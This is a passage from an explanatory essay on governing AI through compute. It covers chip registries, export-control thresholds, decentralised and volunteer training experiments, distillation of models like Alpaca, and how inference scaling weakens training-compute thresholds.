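Controls on new sales do not affect chips that people already own. Shavit proposed a directory of owners for chips made after his scheme began. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the production line. They would record each chip's first owner and update the entry whenever someone resold or damaged the chip. Random inspections would check the directory's accuracy, and officials would investigate any owner who claimed to have lost a large number of chips. Shavit was willing to exempt the small fraction of chips that individuals bought.

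His only answer to the hundreds of thousands of chips sold before any directory existed was that they would matter less as new chips became faster. Sales estimates from Epoch AI make it possible to check this. The last column below converts the combined performance of all AI chips sold each year into an equivalent number of H100s.

| Year | Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | Computing power sold |
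|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 1.3 million H100s |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 5.0 million H100s |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 15.7 million H100s |

Shavit was right that old chips become less important relative to new ones. Chips sold in 2023 supplied only 6 per cent of the three-year total, and a developer with only those chips would be far behind the frontier. But they can still train a model of the same size as when they were new. About 1,600 H100s running for six months at 40 per cent of peak speed perform 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training run, and Nvidia sold around 900,000 H100s in 2023.

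The number of chips outside any directory has grown enormously. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that in January 2026 the US government made chipmakers verify customers' identities as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. By then buyers had acquired the equivalent of 22 million H100s in three years. Even if officials could now account for 99.9 per cent of that computing power, the missing 0.1 per cent would equal 22,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, in less than six months. A thief or smuggler would still have to gather those chips in one place, power them and keep them running, which is much harder than hiding them one at a time.

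Concentrated ownership makes the task easier. At least a seventh of the computing power sold was in chips that Google and Amazon designed mainly for their own data centres, and in those years both companies rented these chips to customers but did not sell them. Most of the rest came from Nvidia, which sells to outside buyers who can resell. Shavit expected data-centre operators to hold most of Nvidia's chips too, because of the chips' price and their need for power and cooling. Epoch AI's estimates count chips by model, not by buyer, so they do not show how many have since moved to smaller owners.

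### When a fixed limit reaches a laptop

To control AI chips, a government needs a definition that excludes consumer devices. The US controls of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both speed and interconnect bandwidth. Heim explained to Wiblin and Harris that a limit on speed alone would have caught gaming cards. Because the government intended to keep the limit fixed while chips improved, a speed limit alone would eventually have caught laptops too: "five years from now you're going to hit a MacBook".

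Heim's estimate of five years was a rough guess. If laptop chips follow the general trend and double in speed every 2.3 years, they become about 4.5 times faster in five years and 20 times faster in ten. The estimate therefore holds only for a laptop that was already within a factor of 4.5 of the limit. Still, it is hard to dispute that laptops get closer to any fixed limit over time.

Adding the bandwidth limit exempted consumer devices, but it also let Nvidia keep selling to China by reducing its chip's bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second while keeping its speed. Heim thought the lower bandwidth would make training a leading model only 10 to 30 per cent more expensive.

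Governments could instead raise the speed limit as consumer devices improve, but each increase would also free older data-centre chips from control. A compute threshold, by contrast, has to fall as training methods improve. If a regulator uses both, more and more training runs will be below the threshold and use uncontrolled chips.

Heim preferred to regulate supercomputers rather than individual chips. He wanted a technical feature that would let a chip work alongside 100 others but not 10,000, and said that how to design one was an open question. The United States already had an export rule for supercomputers, which he recalled as a limit on computing power per square metre. Owners could evade it by placing the machines further apart.

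### One per cent of chips

Heim told people who worried that regulation would reach their own computers that the target was "probably less than 1% of all chips". When Wiblin asked whether he meant chips or computing power, Heim conceded that the share of computing power was probably higher, because AI chips are so much faster. The figure shows how few devices a rule would affect, but the objection is about whether the remaining chips could together train a dangerous model.

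In July 2023 Howard wrote that the GPUs used for training were "the exact same hardware" as those used for games, and that the world had more computing power deployed for games than for AI. The first claim ignores the difference in bandwidth. He gave no figures for the second, but it was plausible then. If a typical gaming card performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per second in a format suited to AI, all the AI chips sold in 2023 would equal about 26 million gaming cards, and gamers probably owned more than that. The AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would equal more than 400 million cards, so more computing power is probably now deployed for AI than for games.

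Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten, defending the plan, argues that even the Chinese government could not link that many devices in secret. At current growth rates, the computing power of consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s, whereas annual sales of AI computing power grew twelvefold between 2023 and 2025. Consumer devices are therefore falling further behind the frontier, a condition on which Heim's reply depends.

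If the compute needed to match a 2026 frontier model halves every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models, then after five years matching it will take between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent of today's phones and computers. That would still be millions of machines, and someone would have to work out how to train a model over slow connections. But a large volunteer project, or criminals who hijack computers, could conceivably assemble that many machines without a government's help.

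If production of consumer hardware grows faster than expected and heads towards twice the current level, Plan A would have governments either cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require a redesign that makes consumer chips useless for training AI. Unlike Shavit's scheme, this would extend control to chips in people's homes, but it would do so through manufacturers, without inspecting anyone's computer. However, the trigger depends only on the amount of hardware, not on how much a given amount can do. Plan A would also require AI companies to publish their research so that others could build comparable models, which would give owners of uncontrolled hardware the most efficient methods available.

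## Demonstrations of training on scattered and consumer machines

Ordinary computers can undermine a limit on training compute only if their owners can make them train one model together. In July 2023 Howard argued that they already could. He pointed to Together Computer, a company that had built a decentralised cloud for AI, and suggested that gamers could install a small program and lend their graphics cards to an open-source training run. He admitted that organising this would be difficult, but huge numbers of people had donated computing time to science through Folding@home and SETI@home.

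On this argument, anyone who links enough personal computers can escape a rule that ignores them, but extending the rule to cover them would require governments to police private machines, which Shavit had called unacceptable. Howard concluded that only bombing data centres and watching every computer in the world could secure the compliance that *Frontier AI Regulation* called for. Shavit had contributed to that proposal, and Howard thanked him for helping to strengthen the critique.

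Folding@home shows that volunteers can supply enough raw computing power to train a large model. In April 2020, more than 700,000 of them provided 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*. If none of it were wasted, that capacity could perform the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of GPT-4's training run in 100 days. But the volunteers' computers run separate simulations and hardly need to communicate, whereas machines training a single model have to exchange data constantly.

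### Why training needs fast links

In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and calculates how each weight should change. The machines then average these changes and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. *Agora* (2026) explains that no machine can start the next step until this exchange is complete. In a data centre, the exchange happens several times a second, according to Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

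A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, produces 14 gigabytes of updates at every step. The table compares a home internet line of 100 megabits per second with the link speeds that Shavit gave for an H100 and a gaming card.

| Connection | Gigabytes per second | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 900 | 0.016 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 64 | 0.22 seconds | 6 hours |
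| Home line | 0.0125 | 19 minutes | 3.5 years |

The gaming card's link is 14 times slower than the H100's, but the home line is about 5,000 times slower than the gaming card's link. Distance between machines is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the type of chip. The table also overstates the home line's speed, since most households upload more slowly than they download.

Reliability is another problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, in a purpose-built data centre, was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Volunteers' computers drop out far more often, because their owners want to use them or turn them off at night.

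### The experiments of 2021 to 2023

Diskin and colleagues, many of them at the Russian technology company Yandex or the AI company Hugging Face, had machines exchange data less often by processing much more text between exchanges. Each machine worked at its own pace until the group had finished a very large batch. The software kept reassigning tasks, so a computer with a weak processor and a good connection might only average other machines' results.

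Forty volunteers used this system to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model. They contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the organisers added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2017. On two tests of Bengali, the model did about as well as one with 33 times as many weights.

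But sahajBERT had only 17 million weights, because its layers shared the same ones, and its updates could cross the home line in under three seconds. Slower connections still reduced training speed. In a controlled test with 16 GPUs, cutting the connections from 25 gigabits per second to between 50 and 200 megabits per second made training about 2.5 times slower. Better load balancing and eight additional part-time GPUs restored 74 per cent of the original speed, but that figure overstates the efficiency because it includes the added GPUs' work.

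Larger models do not fit on one ordinary machine, so developers have to split them across several. Yuan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, designed a scheduler that gives the fastest connections to the machines with the most data to exchange. They tested it on a model with 1.3 billion weights, using 64 V100 GPUs and slowing the links between them to imitate eight locations on three continents. Connections between locations ran at 0.3 to 1.3 gigabits per second. Training was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than with standard software in a data centre, although some links were 100 times slower than those in the data centre.

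Together Computer, the company Howard named, supplied the computing power for this experiment. The experiment offers limited support for his argument. Yuan and colleagues measured speed during partial training runs and never trained the model to completion. They assumed that no machine would fail, and even their slowest link was three times faster than the home line in the table.

When a model is split across machines, making it larger reduces the share of time the chips spend waiting for data. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) called this the square-cube law. Suppose each machine handles a few layers and passes the results to the next. If its work consists of multiplying n × n matrices, the computation grows as n³ but the data it passes on grows only as n². Doubling n therefore requires eight times as much computation but only four times as much communication.

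Ryabinin and colleagues found that, at a network speed of 500 megabits per second, GPUs were busy 18 per cent of the time with a small model and 82 per cent with layers the size of GPT-3's. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of a connection between continents, cut these figures to 3 and 60 per cent.

They then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, which are cheap data-centre GPUs. The GPUs were connected at less than 200 megabits per second, and the cloud provider could withdraw them at any moment. The model learned about as well as an identical one trained by conventional means on 128 A100s. It had a billion weights but reused them so heavily that training it took as much computation as training a model with 13 billion.

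This reuse accounted for much of the efficiency. With it, the T4s reached 92 per cent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, and A100s reached 66 per cent. With an ordinary design, they reached 46 and 32 per cent. The faster chips lost more because they finished their calculations sooner and then had to wait for the network. Faster consumer GPUs will therefore help volunteers less than their speeds suggest, unless home connections or training methods also improve.

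In November 2023, four months after Howard's essay, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced communication much further. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, divides the machines into groups called workers. Each worker trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps without contacting the others, then reports only the total change in its weights. For k workers, the average change is

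Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

where θ is the shared set of weights at the start of the round and θᵢ is worker i's set at the end. A second optimisation method uses Δ, together with the direction of earlier rounds, to update the shared weights. The workers then start the next round from the new version. On the home line in the table, exchanging updates once every 500 steps would cut the total communication time from 3.5 years to less than three days.

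In DiLoCo, averaging the copies of the model did not ruin it, although copies that train separately drift apart. With eight workers and a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computation. When half of the workers' updates were lost at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent.

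The method had limits that matter for Howard's argument. The largest model Douillard and colleagues tried had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models. Every worker had to store the whole model, and each was meant to be a cluster of neighbouring chips. Going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, so using thousands of workers would have brought very little further benefit.

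### Running and reaching the frontier

By the end of 2023, researchers had trained small and medium-sized models over slow links, mostly with data-centre chips. Howard was right that people could train a model together, but these experiments did not establish his conclusion that nobody could enforce a limit on compute, because the proposed limits applied to far larger models.

Patience cannot make up for slow training if the aim is to reach the frontier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth attempting, in years:

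T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, which makes T about four and a half months. A competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, will overtake any run longer than T. Volunteers who needed a year to do four months' work would finish with an outdated model. But rules that slow progress at the frontier give slow projects more time. In Rahman's scenario of strict international limits, T rises to about two years.

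Shavit had considered scattered training in March 2023, before Howard raised it, and cited work by Yuan, Ryabinin and their colleagues as evidence that it was substantially slower and more expensive. He suggested that if training on consumer chips became practical for people with bad intentions, regulators could concentrate on finding data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for undeclared nuclear facilities. They could also regulate the high-capacity network switches that might be needed to connect large numbers of consumer chips. His scheme already covered training runs divided among several data centres, as long as each centre used AI chips.

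Both of Shavit's alternatives would work best against a warehouse full of gaming cards. They would work less well against Howard's volunteers, who would have no data centre to find, or against DiLoCo, which needs no fast switch between sites. Shavit also gave no figure for the penalties or for the largest training run that unmonitored hardware could support, so legislators could not tell from his proposal how low they could set a threshold and still enforce it.

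### The largest runs since 2024

Decentralised training has since grown far beyond the experiments of 2023. In 2024 the INTELLECT-1 project trained a model with 10 billion weights over the internet, using a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that anyone with suitable hardware could help to train over an ordinary internet connection. Its training method, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), exchanges updates infrequently, as DiLoCo does, and compresses them heavily. Slow links had almost ceased to be a bottleneck at this scale. Rahman reports that compression shrank the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing.

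The next table compares these runs with leading models trained in data centres. The figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from a standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. The other figures are the ones Rahman uses.

| Model | Year | Where it was trained | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Data centre | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Data centre | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
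| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Data centre | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

INTELLECT-1 used about 630 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, and Covenant-72B about 140 times less than GPT-5. These ratios suggest that the gap is closing, but two runs are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5 was already seven months old when the Covenant-72B report appeared. Compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in a little over a year, only slightly faster than the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates for the frontier up to 2024.

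Covenant-72B roughly matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in the same month as Howard's essay. Decentralised training took more than two and a half years to catch up with an open model that was weaker than GPT-4. This delay supports the proponents' case for rules that concern only the newest models. If a danger arises at a fixed level of capability, the delay gives a rough idea of how long a rule might prevent people from training a comparable model over the internet. The delay could shrink, since the techniques are public and still improving.

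Covenant-72B was not a project for ordinary gamers either, because methods based on DiLoCo require each participant to hold the complete model. At two bytes per weight, 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes, six times the memory of an RTX 4090, and training needs further memory on top of that. Splitting the model between participants, as Ryabinin and colleagues did, suits small machines better, but this approach has progressed more slowly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which argues that decentralised training is further advanced than many researchers realise, cites a public run from 2025 that split a model with 7.5 billion weights in this way.

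Large companies have a different reason to spread out their training, which is to get enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) both distinguish community projects from runs that a single company divides among its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Nobody could hide such sites, but a rule that measured each data centre separately would not capture the whole run, so regulators would have to add up the compute used for one model across all its sites.

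### A determined developer

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined a harder case than Howard's volunteers, in which a well-funded organisation buys data-centre chips and deliberately disperses them. He built a simulator based on published experiments and concluded that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without any site being large enough to require registration. With connections of 100 megabits per second, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much as in one data centre. Many companies and most governments could therefore afford Shavit's "substantial" penalty at that scale.

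Costs rise steeply after that. Rahman estimates about $31 million in hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Limited memory at each site would also force the developer of the larger run to train too small a model on too much text, so the model would be only as good as one from a well-designed conventional run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's total. Rahman considers this discount too harsh for models that are slightly too small, because they are cheaper to use, but this one would be far too small for its training data. His figures give much stronger support to his claim that scattered training can cross the thresholds than to his claim that it can match current frontier models.

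The simulator also extrapolates a long way. Rahman fitted its main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to up to 250 times more copies. He found that Covenant-72B performed better than several of his assumptions had predicted, which is some reassurance, but its training used about a twentieth of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. He considers the general finding robust but the numbers above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

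Rahman still recommends that governments regulate compute. He proposes registering chips as well as large clusters, and combining the registry with whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Scattered training wastes computing power, so it needs more chips than training in a data centre, and a registry covering most of the supply would make those chips harder to obtain unnoticed. This approach depends on a chip directory like the one Shavit proposed in 2023, and on how many chips went unregistered before the directory began.

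A registry of AI chips would not include gaming cards, so it would not directly address Howard's objection. But his volunteers could hardly work in secret. The sahajBERT project recruited within a community and showed the model's progress on a public dashboard, and a campaign to enlist millions of gamers would be far more visible. Governments would probably find it easily and then struggle to stop it, especially if the participants lived in many countries. People could join and leave during Covenant-72B's training, so the run could continue when any one of them left.

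## Experiments with small models, copied capabilities and computation at use

Scattering chips can hide a large training run from regulators, but a developer may not need a large run at all. A narrow ability, such as guiding a drone, may take little compute to learn. A small model can learn from a large one's answers with little compute. A trained model can also perform better if it does more computation on each question. Each of these possibilities leaves a different gap in a rule that counts only training compute, though people often conflate them.

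### Narrow abilities

Shavit left small models out of his monitoring scheme, though he accepted that some could do serious harm, such as image-recognition software for terrorists' drones. A small number of consumer GPUs is often enough to train such models, and he expected other laws to deal with their misuse.

A neural network can learn a narrow ability with very little compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex by having them play against themselves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board, a network could learn near-perfect play in under three hours on one gaming graphics card. This took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a billionth of the executive order's threshold.

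Some narrow abilities still require a lot of compute, however. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that rate held up to a 19-by-19 board, well beyond the sizes Jones tested, the same card would need more than 90,000 years.

Language models are closer to the dangers that worried policymakers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected results in which specialised training let a small model outperform a much larger one. In 2022 Google gave versions of its PaLM model extra training on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical symbols that standard cleaning methods often delete. On the two hardest tests, the version with 8 billion weights beat the original PaLM with 540 billion, which had taken about 67 times as much compute to train. On two easier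 tests, the extra training helped only about as much as a fivefold increase in compute.

In another experiment from 2022, small models wrote programming puzzles and attempted solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the models trained on the ones that worked. The process added about 0.04 per cent to the original training compute. It raised the smallest model's performance more than switching to a model trained with 22 times as much compute would have.

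These ratios can make small models seem more dangerous than they were, because a small model can overtake a large one while both remain poor. In a third programming experiment, the improved small model solved 7.5 per cent of the problems and the larger one 6.7 per cent. The puzzle method also requires a computer that can check the answers, which works for software but not for the design of a pathogen. But where such checks exist, a threshold chosen with general models in mind could miss a dangerous specialised one. Inspectors under Shavit's proposal could look for suspect training data, such as code that exploits security flaws, but only in training runs large enough to be monitored.

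### Copying a large model

In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the answers of a large "teacher". The student needs far fewer examples because the teacher has already extracted the useful patterns from a huge amount of text.

Two events in early 2023 made this a public issue. In the first, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models developed by Meta. Programmers shrank the smallest version, which had 7 billion weights, to about 3.5 gigabytes by rounding each weight to four bits. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records their progress that March. On the 11th, the model ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and took ten seconds to produce each token. By the 14th, an old Pixel 5 phone could produce one token per second.

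The other event was the release of Alpaca on 13 March. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford described how they had turned the same small LLaMA model into an assistant that followed instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples produced with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and put the cost of reproducing their work at under $600. In a preliminary evaluation, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003.

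The $600 did not cover the training of LLaMA, which took about 4 × 10²² FLOP by the standard approximation. Even with that included, Alpaca's total would be less than 1/2,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A rule that counts each model's training separately leaves out the computation used to train the teacher model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thought that any company offering wide access to its model let competitors nearly clone it. In The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, he predicted that if a company stopped others from selling such clones, people would share them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

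Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, similarly argued in a memo that circulated inside the company in early April that Google had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors, and that OpenAI had none either. According to Fortune (2023), he thought Google was losing its edge to open projects such as LLaMA. The memo is weak evidence that such projects had caught up. When Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, they noted that it was one employee's opinion and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

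Alpaca's similarity to its teacher was also easy to overestimate. The Stanford evaluation tested only single replies to single instructions. Davidson and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Gudibande and others, raise the concern that imitation may help a student model only with the kinds of task in its training examples. If so, a student could look as good as its teacher on everyday requests but fail at tasks missing from its examples.

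Training on more detailed examples seemed to produce more general models. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, was trained on millions of answers in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their reasoning in detail. This added only about 2.5 per cent to its original training compute. Davidson and colleagues judged that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests and seemed "remarkably general". They estimated that ChatGPT had taken about ten times as much compute to train, with a plausible range of 4 to 24 times.

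This kind of imitation cannot extend the frontier, because the student model needs a better model to learn from. Heim likewise said in the interview by Wiblin and Harris that a distilled model such as Alpaca probably would not surpass the original. Copying therefore most weakens rules aimed at a fixed danger, because it shortens the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and cheap models with the same ability.

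Chip controls do little to stop people from copying a model's capabilities by training another model on its outputs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers ask and receive, and limit how often they can use a model. But Alpaca needed only 52,000 examples, and several accounts could collect that many without standing out among millions of users.

### Running a copied model

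Someone who already has a model's weights can run it without training a student model. Shavit accepted that consumer GPUs could run even an illegally trained model, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. He treated the spread of such models as "beyond the scope of this work". Trager, Harack and colleagues, including Heim, gave the same risk as one reason for international rules in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).

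Heim saw cloud companies as a second point of control. Leading models in 2023 took up between half a terabyte and a terabyte, he said, while an AI chip had 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one model took between 7 and 25 chips. Most developers used a cloud company's data centres, and Heim suggested that the company could refuse to run unlicensed models. It could also cut off a customer who started doing something dangerous, which a government cannot do once a chip has left the country.

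Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work, which Heim acknowledged as a difficulty. They know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not whether the chips are training one large model, training ten small ones or running a finished one. They would need to know more to refuse unlicensed models. Controls on the cloud would also not stop someone running a small model on a phone, or an organisation able to buy 25 chips of its own.

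### More computation for each answer

Copying spreads abilities that already exist, whereas extra computation during use can bring out abilities that a model did not show at the end of training. A regulator who tested the model at that point could underestimate what it could do.

Jones's Hex players examined possible sequences of moves before choosing one, and a larger search took more compute. Jones varied its size from 1 position to 512 and compared the results with those of networks that had trained for longer. A tenfold increase in training compute made it possible to cut compute during play about 15-fold without affecting performance. Over the range tested, the relationship for a fixed level of skill was

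I = k × T^(−a)

where I is the compute used during play, T is the training compute, k is a constant and a is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.2.

Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that training has to prepare a network for every position that might arise, whereas a search deals only with the position on the board.

Using 15 times as much compute per answer to cut training compute by a factor of ten can still save compute overall, because training takes vastly more than a single use. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁴. If the rate for Hex applied to GPT-3, a developer could save nine-tenths of the training compute by using 14 more seconds of an A100's peak output for each answer. The extra compute would cancel the saving after about 64 million answers. A popular service would soon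 reach that number, but someone who wanted help with one weapon would never need that many answers.

In mid-2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far training compute and inference compute could be traded for each other using five techniques, including searching through moves, drawing many answers from a model and having it reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique could cut one kind of compute about tenfold in exchange for a somewhat more than tenfold increase in the other. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000. On tasks where a computer could easily check the answers, a million times more inference compute might make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. They thought hacking might be such a task.

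In AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, extra inference compute had already made up for a large reduction in training compute. A version with 300 million weights and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion weights and a thousand attempts, although the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Each attempt by the smaller version used about one-thirtieth as much compute, so its total inference compute was only about 33 times as high.

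In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues compared many kinds of improvement by estimating how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without each one. They called this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. If an improved model trained with C operations reaches the score of an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. The table gives some of their estimates.

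| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers to a maths problem | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Software that has the model plan, test and revise a program | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

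"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimated how much more training compute would be needed to match the gains from techniques applied after training. For most of the techniques, the answer was more than five times as much, while their one-time cost was typically less than 1 per cent of the cost of training. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with planning software outperformed GPT-4 without it.

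The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their methods. A gain can also look huge because extra training compute barely helps on the test. Davidson and colleagues considered one estimate, 1.2 million for a mathematics test, implausible. Most importantly, many of the improvements helped with only a few kinds of task, whereas more training compute usually helps with nearly all of them.

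People therefore raised this doubt before 2024, but late in the debate. Jones was writing about research budgets, while Villalobos and Atkinson addressed governance and advised anyone trying to control dangerous capabilities to take extra inference into account. *Frontier AI Regulation* briefly discussed improvements after deployment. Davidson and colleagues gave the fullest warning. They wrote that a system for monitoring large training runs would not detect cheap later improvements, and they wanted governance to cover both those improvements and the use of models. They thanked Anderljung and Sastry for comments, so leading proponents knew of the argument. But by then the executive order with its training threshold was already in force.

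### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that the model's results on a difficult mathematics test improved both with more of this training and with more compute for each answer. Its next reasoning model, o3, followed in December. According to the forum post *Scaling inference*, o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average online worker scored 75 per cent, but each puzzle cost about $3,000 at the model's highest setting.

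Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, described how a model could stay below a training compute threshold but perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much compute when it runs, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. He thought this might already have happened with OpenAI's deep research system, which was built on o3. The system was technically below 10²⁶ FLOP but may well have outperformed models trained with that much.

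Ord wanted to keep thresholds, since the most capable models would probably still need the most training compute. He suggested adding a second, lower threshold for models specially trained for long reasoning, or basing rules on how a model performs in tests with a large amount of inference compute. The first option would bring more developers under the rule and make it harder to tell who is covered. The second would give up the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that officials can apply it before the model exists.

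Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that more inference can make up for less training, but casts doubt on Ord's thousandfold example. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70 per cent on a test of advanced science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about ten times as much used 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14, which is close to the figure for Hex.

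Scores also levelled off beyond some number of tokens on each of the four tests examined, and models with more training did better at any given amount of inference. A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day suggests that, on the hardest tasks, extra inference is a poor substitute for training. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. Each additional token improved its score on a test of scientific programming about five times as much as the smaller model's, but the smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

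This supports the use of training thresholds, though the data are limited. Companies do not disclose the training compute of most closed models, so many of the figures are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a check on each answer, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest trade-off between training compute and compute at use. Models have also generally become able to use more tokens before their scores level off.

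Developers can also use heavy inference to train the next model. They let a model reason at length, train a new one to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and after 40 days its network could play at a professional level without search. Nobody has shown that language models can improve as much by this method, but Ord cites reports that OpenAI used o1 to generate training data for o3. The inference done during development counts towards a training threshold, so a rule could cover the company that does it. Anyone who later obtained the model would get the ability without having to run the long reasoning.

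### The chips that heavy use requires

If a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute, controlling chips still limits the harm. Ord calculates that if each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Someone who steals the weights still has to pay for the chips to run them. A criminal group attacking thousands of companies at once would need many chips or a large cloud account, which Heim's proposal to control access through cloud companies would cover.

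This protection is weakest against someone with only a few tasks. Suppose a developer expects to answer N questions and wants to spend as little compute as possible in total. The total is T + N × I, and under the relationship that Jones found, it is lowest when

T = a × N × I

With a at 1.2, training takes about 55 per cent of the total and use about 45 per cent. This fits a prediction by Epoch AI, reported in *Scaling inference*, that leading developers will probably spend similar amounts on each. Sastry and colleagues cited company estimates that gave inference a larger share. By the same formula, someone who needs only a millionth as many answers does best with a training run about 500 times smaller and nearly 1,900 times as much compute per answer. The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found make so large an exchange impossible on many tasks, but people who need few answers still have an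 incentive to choose small training runs that no threshold covers.

Companies with many customers train small models on far more text than would get the best performance from their training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models have shrunk by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Training this way takes more compute to reach a given level of performance, so a compute threshold is more likely to cover the model. It also makes the finished model easier to run on a few chips if the weights leak.

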